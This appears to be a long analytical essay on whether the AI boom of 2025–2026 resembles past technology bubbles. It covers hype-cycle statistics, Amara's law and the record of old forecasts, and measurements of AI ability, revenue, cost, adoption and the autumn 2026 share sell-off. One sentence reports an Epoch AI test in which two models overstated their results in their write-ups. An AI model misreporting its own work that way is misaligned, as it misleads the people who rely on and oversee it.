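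In August 2024, *The Economist* estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

If "rising again" means reaching widespread use, these two figures imply that of every 100 technologies, 20 fall into the trough and recover, 30 fall in and don't, and 50 never enter it. *The Economist* notes that many technologies come into wide use without such ups and downs, but the two estimates don't show how many. If 30 of the 50 do, then technologies that avoid the trough succeed more often than those that enter it (60% compared with 40%), and a trough is a bad sign. If only 10 do, their success rate is 20%, and a trough is a good sign. The estimate that most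 technologies don't recover from the trough is therefore less discouraging than it sounds, because most technologies that avoid it might fail too.

Other counts give different results. In *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, a blog post for corporate managers, Dahlen (2025) says that 31% of technologies at the peak eventually reach mainstream use, taking more than seven years on average. Dahlen gives no source or method, so the figure deserves little weight. By contrast, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages of the cycle and became widely accepted.

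That is hard to reconcile with a fifth. One possible reason is that researchers have to judge what counts as following the curve. They also have to judge why a technology left Gartner's charts, since it may have become ordinary, lost people's interest or been renamed by analysts. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) reports that researchers had by then found little experimental support for the hype cycle. It also shows that a very simple mathematical model of how research impact grows can produce curves of the same shape. If so, a dip in attention may be a normal stage in the spread of an idea and only weak evidence of how good the idea is.

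*The Economist*'s estimates are probably the best available, but they are too rough to support anything more precise than "roughly half recover, perhaps fewer".

### Small entries and a large technology

Even accurate figures for Gartner's entries might not apply to AI, because most of the entries are much smaller than AI. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018), a paper that models how disillusionment spreads between people, reports that Gartner publishes around 100 hype cycles a year, covering about 1,900 technologies. Some entries are as much management techniques as technologies, such as customer relationship management, which spent about twenty years in the cycle before it became normal in business.

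Gartner also divides AI into many parts. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* added quantum AI, embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) and sovereign AI (a country's effort to develop and control its own AI). The 2025 chart included ModelOps, a set of practices for managing AI models once they are in use. Companies could abandon ModelOps, or just stop using the term, without giving up AI.

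A broad technology has more ways to succeed than any one of its parts. Suppose AI consists of ten entries, each with a 40% chance of recovering from a trough. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one recovered would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. The true figure would be lower, because a flaw in the underlying models would affect all ten, but it would still be higher than 40%.

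Success in Gartner's charts is also a much lower standard than transformation. Object-oriented programming reached the end of the curve, but it didn't transform the economy as railways did. So the six-in-ten failure rate probably overstates the chance that every form of AI will fall out of ordinary use, and greatly understates the chance that AI will fail to transform the economy.

Generative AI is a better test because it is one of the broadest entries. BigDATAwire (2025) reports that Gartner had placed it in the trough by the summer of 2025, although Senator still put it just short of the peak a year later. Taken at face value, *The Economist*'s estimate would give generative AI about a 40% chance of recovery.

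There are good reasons to be cautious about applying the average outcome of past troughs to AI. Gartner (2026) wrote in October that AI investment remained strong, but that companies were getting uneven value from it. Expert systems were in a very different position in 1990, when funding and interest had collapsed. If Gartner calls both situations a trough, the average may be a poor guide to either. Gartner's analysts also rated nearly every entry on the 2024 AI chart as having "high" or "transformational" benefit, and remarked that this was unusual. These ratings are some evidence that AI technologies differ from the average entry, but the analysts made them during a boom, for a firm that sells advice about AI.

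A fairer comparison would include only technologies that were as broad as AI and had entered a trough. There have been so few of these that a count would again mean relying on a handful of case histories.

### The missing rate

The main counts begin from different groups, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Count | Starts with | What the figure estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
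| Sorescu and colleagues | Major innovations | Chance of a share price bust, if the innovation is important | 73% |
| Warren and Gildea | Construction booms | Chance of a share price bust, whatever becomes of the technology | 75% |
| *The Economist* | Technologies in Gartner's trough | Chance of recovery after a loss of confidence | 40% |

Neither the 73% nor the 60% shows whether a crash in AI shares would be a good or bad sign. The 73% leaves out failures, and the 60% counts technologies that never leave the trough, which is a different kind of bust from a share crash.

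By Bayes' rule, a share price bust multiplies the odds that a technology is important by 0.73 ÷ f, where f is the rate of such busts among technologies that never became important. None of these counts gives f. The table shows how much f matters for a technology that starts with a 20% chance of being important.

| Rate of busts among failures (f) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of importance after a bust |
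|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.92 | 42% |
| 50% | 1.46 | 27% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 17% |
| 100% | 0.73 | 15% |

The last row assumes that the shares of every failed technology crashed. Even then, a crash lowers the chance of success only from 20% to 15%, because the shares of most successful technologies crashed too. So if the 73% is roughly right and applies to AI, a crash in AI shares could never be strong evidence that AI won't matter. It could be much stronger evidence that AI will matter, if the shares of failed technologies rarely crashed.

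We can use Warren and Gildea's figure to make a rough guess at f. If 40 of the 200 construction booms involved technologies that became important, and 73% of those 40 went bust, they would account for about 29 of the roughly 150 busts. The other 121 busts would have come from the remaining 160 booms, a rate of 76%. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.97, so a bust hardly changes the forecast.

But 73% may be too low for technologies that have already had a boom, as AI has. Some of the 51 major innovations presumably had no boom, and so could not have had a bust. If 90% of the successful construction booms went bust, rather than 73%, the rate among the others falls to 71% and the ratio rises to about 1.26. A bust would then raise a 20% chance of success to 24%. The calculation combines figures from samples that define booms, busts and technologies differently, and the 40 successes are an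 assumption, so it can't settle whether a bust slightly raises or slightly lowers the chance of success. It does suggest the effect could easily be small.

The Brush comparison is another reason to expect a small effect today. A failed technology's share price can't crash if nobody can buy its shares, so f was probably low in 1880s Cleveland. People can now buy shares in almost any fashionable technology within minutes. If that makes crashes more common among both successes and failures, both rates move towards 100% and their ratio moves towards 1.

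Gartner's old charts could help measure f, because they name technologies that later disappeared. A researcher would need to pick out the broader entries, find companies that depended on each one, and record how far their shares fell. Finding the companies would be hardest, because many failed technologies were small projects inside large firms and never had their own share price.

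## Amara's law and the record of forecasts

Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Researchers have checked more than a thousand old technology forecasts, and their results give the law little support as a general rule. Supporters of a technology often quote the law when the technology disappoints. Applied to AI, it suggests that any disappointment in the next few years will be temporary and that forecasts for the 2040s are too modest.

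### Where the saying comes from

Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American think tank. Nobody seems to know when he first made the remark. The website Futility Closet dates it to 1978, while Ridley reports in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that Amara's colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. One of them, Paul Saffo, told Ridley that Amara considered it an observation, not a law, and was uncomfortable having his name on it. Saffo added that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s.

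The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider included a similar line in his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, where he already called it "a modern maxim". In his version, people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Ridley thinks the change comes much later, with people expecting too much of an invention in its first ten years, getting it about right at fifteen, and expecting too little in its first twenty.

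These versions contradict each other about ten-year forecasts, which should be too low according to Licklider's maxim and too high according to Ridley. Amara's own wording gives no time spans, so it fits either.

### A version that could be wrong

To test Amara's law, we need to define its short run and long run in years. Under Ridley's definitions, forecasts of a technology's effects within about ten years should be too high on average, and forecasts for more than twenty years ahead should be too low.

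Amara's law has a plausible explanation. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1963, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that people tend to extend the present along a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Digitopoly makes a similar point about the internet, whose effects built on one another as hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented at once. Suppose people expect a technology's effect to grow by 10 units a year, but it starts at 1 unit and grows by 40% a year. The effect would fall short of expectations for about 15 years and then exceed them.

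| Years ahead | Forecast | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 29 |
| 15 | 150 | 156 |
| 20 | 200 | 837 |

The forecast is right at about fifteen years, as Ridley says, but only because of the growth rates in the example. If the effect grew by 25% a year, the forecast would stay too high for almost 25 years. If growth stopped after year ten, the forecast would stay too high permanently.

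A list of successful technologies can't test Amara's law because it leaves out the failures, which have no large long-run effect for anyone to underestimate. Suppose people predict that each of ten technologies will have an effect of 100 after 25 years. Two reach 300 and the other eight come to nothing, so the average is 60 and the forecasts as a group were much too high. But anyone who looks only at the two successes will find that people underestimated both.

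Ridley's main examples of Amara's law are the internet, the human genome project, electricity and steam locomotives. American nuclear power is a counterexample. The official 1974 forecast looked 26 years ahead and was more than ten times too high.

One of Ridley's examples also fits the law less well than he suggests. He cites Paul Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine as the kind of mistake people make once the early hype has faded. But Krugman made the comparison in 1998, during the dot-com boom, and his forecast was too low over a short run of only about seven years.

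### Scored forecasts of technology

Most studies of old forecasts check whether a predicted technology existed by a given date. This method can reveal overestimates but not underestimates, because a technology that arrived early or became far more important than expected counts as a correct prediction. These studies are therefore better at testing the law's claim of short-run overestimation than its claim of long-run underestimation.

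In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% received an average rating of at least "a good prediction" that had come true, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication were among the best predictions, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Muehlhauser interprets the book as implying that Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% of the list to come true.

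Most of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were too bold, although by Amara's law forecasts made 33 years ahead should be too cautious. Computing and communication were the exception, with about 80% of forecasts correct, while no other field reached 50%. Kay (1998) similarly writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. The long-run half of Amara's law may therefore hold for electronics, but Kahn and Wiener's forecasts are evidence against it in other fields.

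Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied timing, which can show whether events came earlier or later than predicted. The project behind their paper checked 310 forecasts at first and 1,055 after an extension in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

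If Amara's law is right that people expect too much too soon, most events should have come later than predicted. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. That is evidence against the short-run half of the law, but perhaps not strong evidence, because events that never happened have no date to compare, and their forecasts may have been left out. The study can't test the long-run half because it excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers.

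Kott and Perconti looked at exactly those long horizons. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 to 1. A prediction was entirely true if, anywhere in the world, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in even experimental use. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. The two researchers repeated the overall figure in a 2025 article for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

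The gap between 76% and 14% comes partly from the scoring. Suppose a 1996 forecast said armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and the drone appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as true, while Fye and colleagues would count it as false because the drone arrived more than seven years early. Early arrivals would be evidence for the long-run half of the law, but Kott and Perconti's method doesn't distinguish them from on-time ones. They also didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a serious limitation. Their study therefore supports neither half of the law, though it shows that some long-range forecasts are worth reading.

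Forecasts by formula avoid some of these problems. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested predictions that extended past trends in many technologies. They found no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, the opposite of what Amara's law implies. But the study only tests predictions based on trends, and people can misjudge a technology even if its trend is steady.

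Amara's law is also about the effects of technology, which are harder to predict than inventions. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions by Americans that he examined had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, and experts in a field did no better than anyone else. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a device but badly misjudge its economic effects, and most of the later studies would not record the mistake.

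In several of these studies, the type of technology seems to matter more than the number of years ahead. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts and found large errors in both directions. Some of the factory systems promised in the 1980s fell short, while the internet spread much faster in the 1990s than expected. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Odlyzko writes that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but names mobile phones and computers as exceptions. AI runs on computers, which gives its supporters some reason to hope it will be another exception, but it also ran on computers in the 1960s, when its forecasters were far too optimistic.

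### Why the scores differ so much

How accurate forecasters seem depends heavily on which ones researchers choose. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, reports scores for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose records were neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky chose them because they had thought seriously about developments somewhat like AI and were not famous merely for having been right. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged their record to be quite bad. Neither group is representative of forecasters in general.

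Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that a central store of data with "wide access" would be operating sometime between 1971 and 1991. Early computer networks arguably met that description in time if "wide" means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions. Depending on the reading, a judge can use the same forecast to support either half of Amara's law.

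Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities, and there is usually nothing to compare them with. A 45% success rate is impressive for long shots but poor for near-certainties. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of several hundred long-range forecasts, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. One problem was that the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. Open Philanthropy cites a 1975 forecast of which antennas deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

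### How much AI's old promises should count

The early forecasts about AI fit only the short-run half of Amara's law. Herbert Simon's ten-year forecast about chess was too optimistic, as the law would predict, but so were forecasts with longer horizons. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 1970, he moved the date back sixteen years, estimating that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine had arrived by the end of that range in 2004, 34 years after the forecast.

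Muehlhauser studied AI forecasts partly to examine the view that AI has been oversold repeatedly, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. He describes only one period when leading researchers widely promised human-level AI, with a peak between 1956 and 1973. Few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because they had learned from the earlier failure. Companies and researchers oversold AI again in the 1980s, but that hype was mostly about expert systems.

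It is also unclear how many researchers shared the early optimism. Most early AI papers contained nothing about how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to publish their views. The 65 forecasts he examined aren't a representative sample. About 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

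The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best sceptic of the period, criticised the methods AI researchers were using rather than relying on a record of broken promises. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, to be weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admits he can't be sure it would have persuaded him at the time. Dreyfus often wrote as if the problems applied to any digital computer, but his arguments applied to computers programmed by the methods of the day. That distinction became important when neural networks replaced those methods.

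The old promises are a poor guide to whether today's predicted dates for AGI are too early or too late, because the methods have changed. The accuracy of recent AI forecasts is a more direct check.

### Recent forecasts about AI

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasting website Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, such as what the best score on a test of AI would be, the site combined its users' forecasts into a probability distribution over possible values. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true value should land in the upper half of the distribution about as often as in the lower half.

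Prieto found no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole, but the results differed by type of question. AI did better than forecasters expected on benchmarks, which are standard tests of its abilities. Computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected, and economic measures may have as well. One explanation is that AI's abilities were improving faster than its influence on the world. Prieto is cautious about this because some questions had little to do with AI. Several concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The combined forecasts also beat chance only narrowly, and most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

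A later survey suggests that by 2025 commercial use was growing quickly too. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
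| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

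Amara's law and Licklider's maxim both imply that one-year forecasts should be too high. Five of these seven forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. The results aren't independent, because most of them depended on the same few models, but they are the opposite of what a history of hype would suggest.

The revenue forecast is the most striking because the forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters also expected revenue only to double or triple. It grew about 4.8-fold from the actual rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling from that rate would have given only $19.2 billion.

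Revenue is closer to an effect on the economy than a test score is, but it measures what customers paid rather than what they gained. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Good forecasts for one year don't settle the argument over AGI, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

### A change of mind

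In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference, found many people there preoccupied with the dangers of AI, and criticised them in an article for Vox. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he calls that dismissal an obvious mistake and says they were right to take seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change society.

Matthews had assumed that if AI were important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. Their preparations turned out to be a poor guide, since even most computer scientists failed to foresee the success of deep learning. Matthews had also distrusted arguments that required several imaginative leaps, but now thinks such reasoning worked surprisingly well in this case. As a more recent success, the essay cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who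 in 2024 forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. By the time Matthews wrote, spending was on course for $650–700 billion.

This is useful evidence against dismissing people because their predictions sound strange. But Matthews chose these forecasters partly because they had been right, and he mentions another group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculation went badly wrong. He also works for Open Philanthropy, since renamed, which funds AI safety work. Most of the successful predictions are about how capable AI would become and how much money would go into it. They don't test the prediction that worries the forecasters most, that AI could cause a catastrophe. Matthews remains very sceptical of some of their forecasts, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

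### Finding, rule of thumb or saying

As a claim about technologies in general, Amara's law is a saying, not a research finding. None of these studies shows forecasts changing from too high to too low as the horizon lengthens, and outside computing, long-range forecasts have more often been too high.

Amara's law works better as a rule of thumb for technologies that have already proved useful to paying customers and are still improving. Someone watching the internet in 2002 could have used it to avoid mistaking a delay for a failure. But they would first have needed evidence that the internet was useful, which the law can't provide. Albright more helpfully explains the good forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list by noting that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper before 1967, and the forecasters could see the trend.

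Ridley's forecast shows how hard it is to prove Amara's law wrong. Soon after a computer program beat the world's best Go players, he predicted that self-driving cars would seem disappointing ten years later and would suddenly be everywhere ten years after that. About a decade later, Waymo's driverless cars are an everyday service in some American cities, but most people have never ridden in one. People can say that the cars are ahead of Ridley's schedule or right on it, depending on which fact they choose.

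## Measurements of AI in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2026, AI does much better on the five tests than Concorde or American nuclear power did, and almost as well as the internet did in 2000.

| Test | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Works outside demonstrations | Pass, mainly in work whose results people or programs can check |
| Users pay without subsidy | Mixed: customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year, but investors cover large losses |
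| Cost falling | Pass, for a fixed level of ability |
| No known limit | Mixed: errors, electricity and money |
| Spreading across activities | Pass for use, unclear for output |

Nobody knows yet how AI will turn out, so hindsight can't have influenced these scores. Enthusiasm for AI or dislike of it could have, because several results depend on what one chooses to measure.

### Work outside demonstrations

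The clearest successes are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A company can't stage a proof of this kind as it could a demonstration, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote it.

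Other results have had practical consequences. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a model working with one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken people 20 years of combined work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but outsiders could check them.

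AI does worse when nobody can check an answer quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on the questions before rejected both results. Part of the reason may be that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can mark the answers, but no program can mark a research idea.

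Results in schools are also uneven. Google DeepMind found in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its AI tutor raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Liu and colleagues reported in October that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. Because similar products had opposite effects, how well an AI tutor performs when tested is a poor guide to its value in a classroom.

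### Paid use

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more, and the report attributed the shortfall to slowing demand from businesses and consumers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion.

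Annualised revenue can differ from the money a company receives over a year. OpenAI, for example, adds its subscription sales to a yearly projection of recent product use, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Outsiders also have trouble establishing the figure. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026) describes a day in October when the Nasdaq fell 1.25% and a report put OpenAI's annualised revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates.

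The figure is better evidence of continued use than sales of 3D televisions, which showed only that people had bought the sets. Some AI customers pay for what they use, so their bills fall if they lose interest. Subscriptions are weaker evidence because people forget to cancel them.

AI does not fully pass this test because investors pay for so much of the work. How much this matters depends on where the losses come from. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services, spends $6 billion running them and spends $8 billion training its next model. It loses $4 billion, but its customers pay more than it costs to serve them. If running the services cost $12 billion instead, the company would lose money on them even before paying for training, as eToys did on toys. Two companies with the same total loss could therefore have very different prospects. A company that loses money only because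 of training is still at risk, since it can't stop training new models unless its rivals stop too.

### The cost of a given ability

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports that the price of using a model that scored about as well as the original ChatGPT on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a roughly 280-fold drop. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These declines are far steeper than the decline in solar panel prices.

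The newest abilities can also be cheap compared with human labour. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. A typical one would have taken a world expert about a day or less.

Yet total spending keeps rising, because people use the savings to attempt harder work. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a harder task needs fifty times as many tokens, the bill is five times as large. Each generation of models has also tended to cost more to train. AI would fail this test if we measured the cost of staying at the frontier rather than the cost of a fixed ability. But the cost of a fixed ability is a better indicator of whether the technology will matter, because most businesses don't need the best model available.

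Falling prices may hurt investors. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and other American companies were adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. The models are cheap and easy to adapt, and they work well. Such competition passes the gains on to users, much as it did with fibre-optic cable.

### Known limits

Electricity is the most tangible limit. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The 2030 figure is around 3% of the world's electricity today. The world could produce that much, though individual regions may struggle. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites research which found that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses.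 These increases have contributed to a public backlash.

JP Morgan projected even faster growth, with companies building 122 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2030 at a cost of $5–7 trillion, according to INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*. Running at full power all year, these data centres would use about 1,070 terawatt-hours, more than twice the increase the energy agency expects. Data centres don't always run at full power, and some of the new ones will replace old ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some of them may not be built. Funding could also run short, because JP Morgan thought the usual sources of funding could not supply the $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 alone.

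*The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025), the working paper behind that article, concludes that the attempt to reach AGI by adding more data, chips and money must fail. The argument is about AGI and the general-purpose models meant to lead to it. Companies could fail to build AGI this way and still have a very useful product.

Training data may also run out. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers would have used all the good public text that people have written. Developers have since relied more on problems with checkable answers, which a computer can generate without limit. This seems to have worked well in mathematics and programming, but it is less clear what could replace human text in other fields.

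Unreliability could reduce AI's usefulness more than any shortage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues that they can't be reliable without an internal model of the world, and that without reliability their profits will be limited. In *The AI bubble is all over now, baby*, he nevertheless expects language models to survive the crash. The independent firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

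These figures partly support Marcus, because a lawyer or doctor can't safely use an assistant that usually guesses when it doesn't have the answer. But the range from 4% to 59% shows that guessing, unlike the sonic boom of supersonic airliners, is not a fixed property of the technology. A model could reach 0% by declining every question, so a low rate is useful only if the model still answers most of the questions it can answer correctly.

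### Spread and productivity

People adopted AI faster than they adopted the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports that 39% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. It puts adoption of the internet at about 20% after two years and of the personal computer at about 20% after three. By October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Altman. The internet reached a billion people in about 2005, a decade after Netscape's share sale.

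The comparison with early internet adoption favors AI, because AI's users already had computers, phones and internet connections. They could try it for free in a few seconds, while a household in 1996 had to buy a computer and a modem to get online. Surveys also count people as users even if they only ask AI for a recipe once a week.

Businesses seem to be adopting AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in producing goods and services in the past two weeks. An article quoted in *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2025) used the answers to estimate that 11% of Americans, weighted by employment, were using AI at work in November 2025. The estimate had fallen by one percentage point, with a sharp fall among firms with more than 250 employees. The survey may undercount use, because its question leaves out some uses that other surveys count and managers may not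 know whether their staff use AI. Still, the fall at large firms was a poor sign three years into the boom, but OpenAI's rapid revenue growth in the following year suggests that the fall was temporary or that the survey had missed much of the demand.

AI has had small effects on employment in several occupations. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, though the Philippine industry was still adding workers. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, just over 0.1% of American jobs. It also thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. The layoff count could be too high because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low because others may quietly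 hire fewer people.

In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it. The system reads images and isn't a chatbot, so the result is evidence for AI in the broad sense rather than for the products behind the present boom.

The productivity statistics don't yet show a transformation. American output per hour grew by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, faster than was usual in the 2010s, but AI is only one possible cause. The economist Dean Baker told Graham and Janis (2026) in August that the productivity data did not match the hype.

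AI's effect on productivity could be real but too small to see easily. Bick and colleagues estimated that in 2024 people used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it made that work 25% more productive, productivity across the whole economy would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%. A calculation from revenue gives a similar result. If American customers paid $100 billion a year for AI and gained three times as much from it, the gain would be about 1% of national output. Spread over four years, that would add a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

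The dip in the productivity J-curve would make early gains even harder to see, but that doesn't mean large gains are coming. If AI were already automating most office work, output per hour should be growing much faster than it is.

### Whether generative AI entered a trough

Gartner had moved generative AI into its "trough of disillusionment" by the summer of 2025. Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez looked for signs of this trough in data on venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. They found growth instead, according to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from Esade, the Spanish business school where one of them works. Media attention fluctuated, and website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which they think may have been because of university holidays. Traffic then recovered as companies released better models.

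The study is good evidence that funding for generative AI and interest in it had not collapsed as they did at the end of the expert systems boom. It is weaker evidence about disappointment, because a company can be unhappy with its AI project while its employees visit ChatGPT every day. In October 2026, Gartner complained about uneven value rather than lack of interest. Venture capital also tends to grow during a bubble, so rising investment can't show that hopes are realistic.

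### The sell-off

Share prices fell sharply that autumn. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) gives the figures for Nvidia and the two indexes, and *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) gives those for Oracle, a cloud company, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power.

| | Fall | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47.5% | 6 October to 20 November 2026 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 17.9% | 6 October to 20 November 2026 |
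| S&P 500 | 11.6% | 6 October to 20 November 2026 |
| Oracle | 48.1% | Start of 2026 to the November sell-off |
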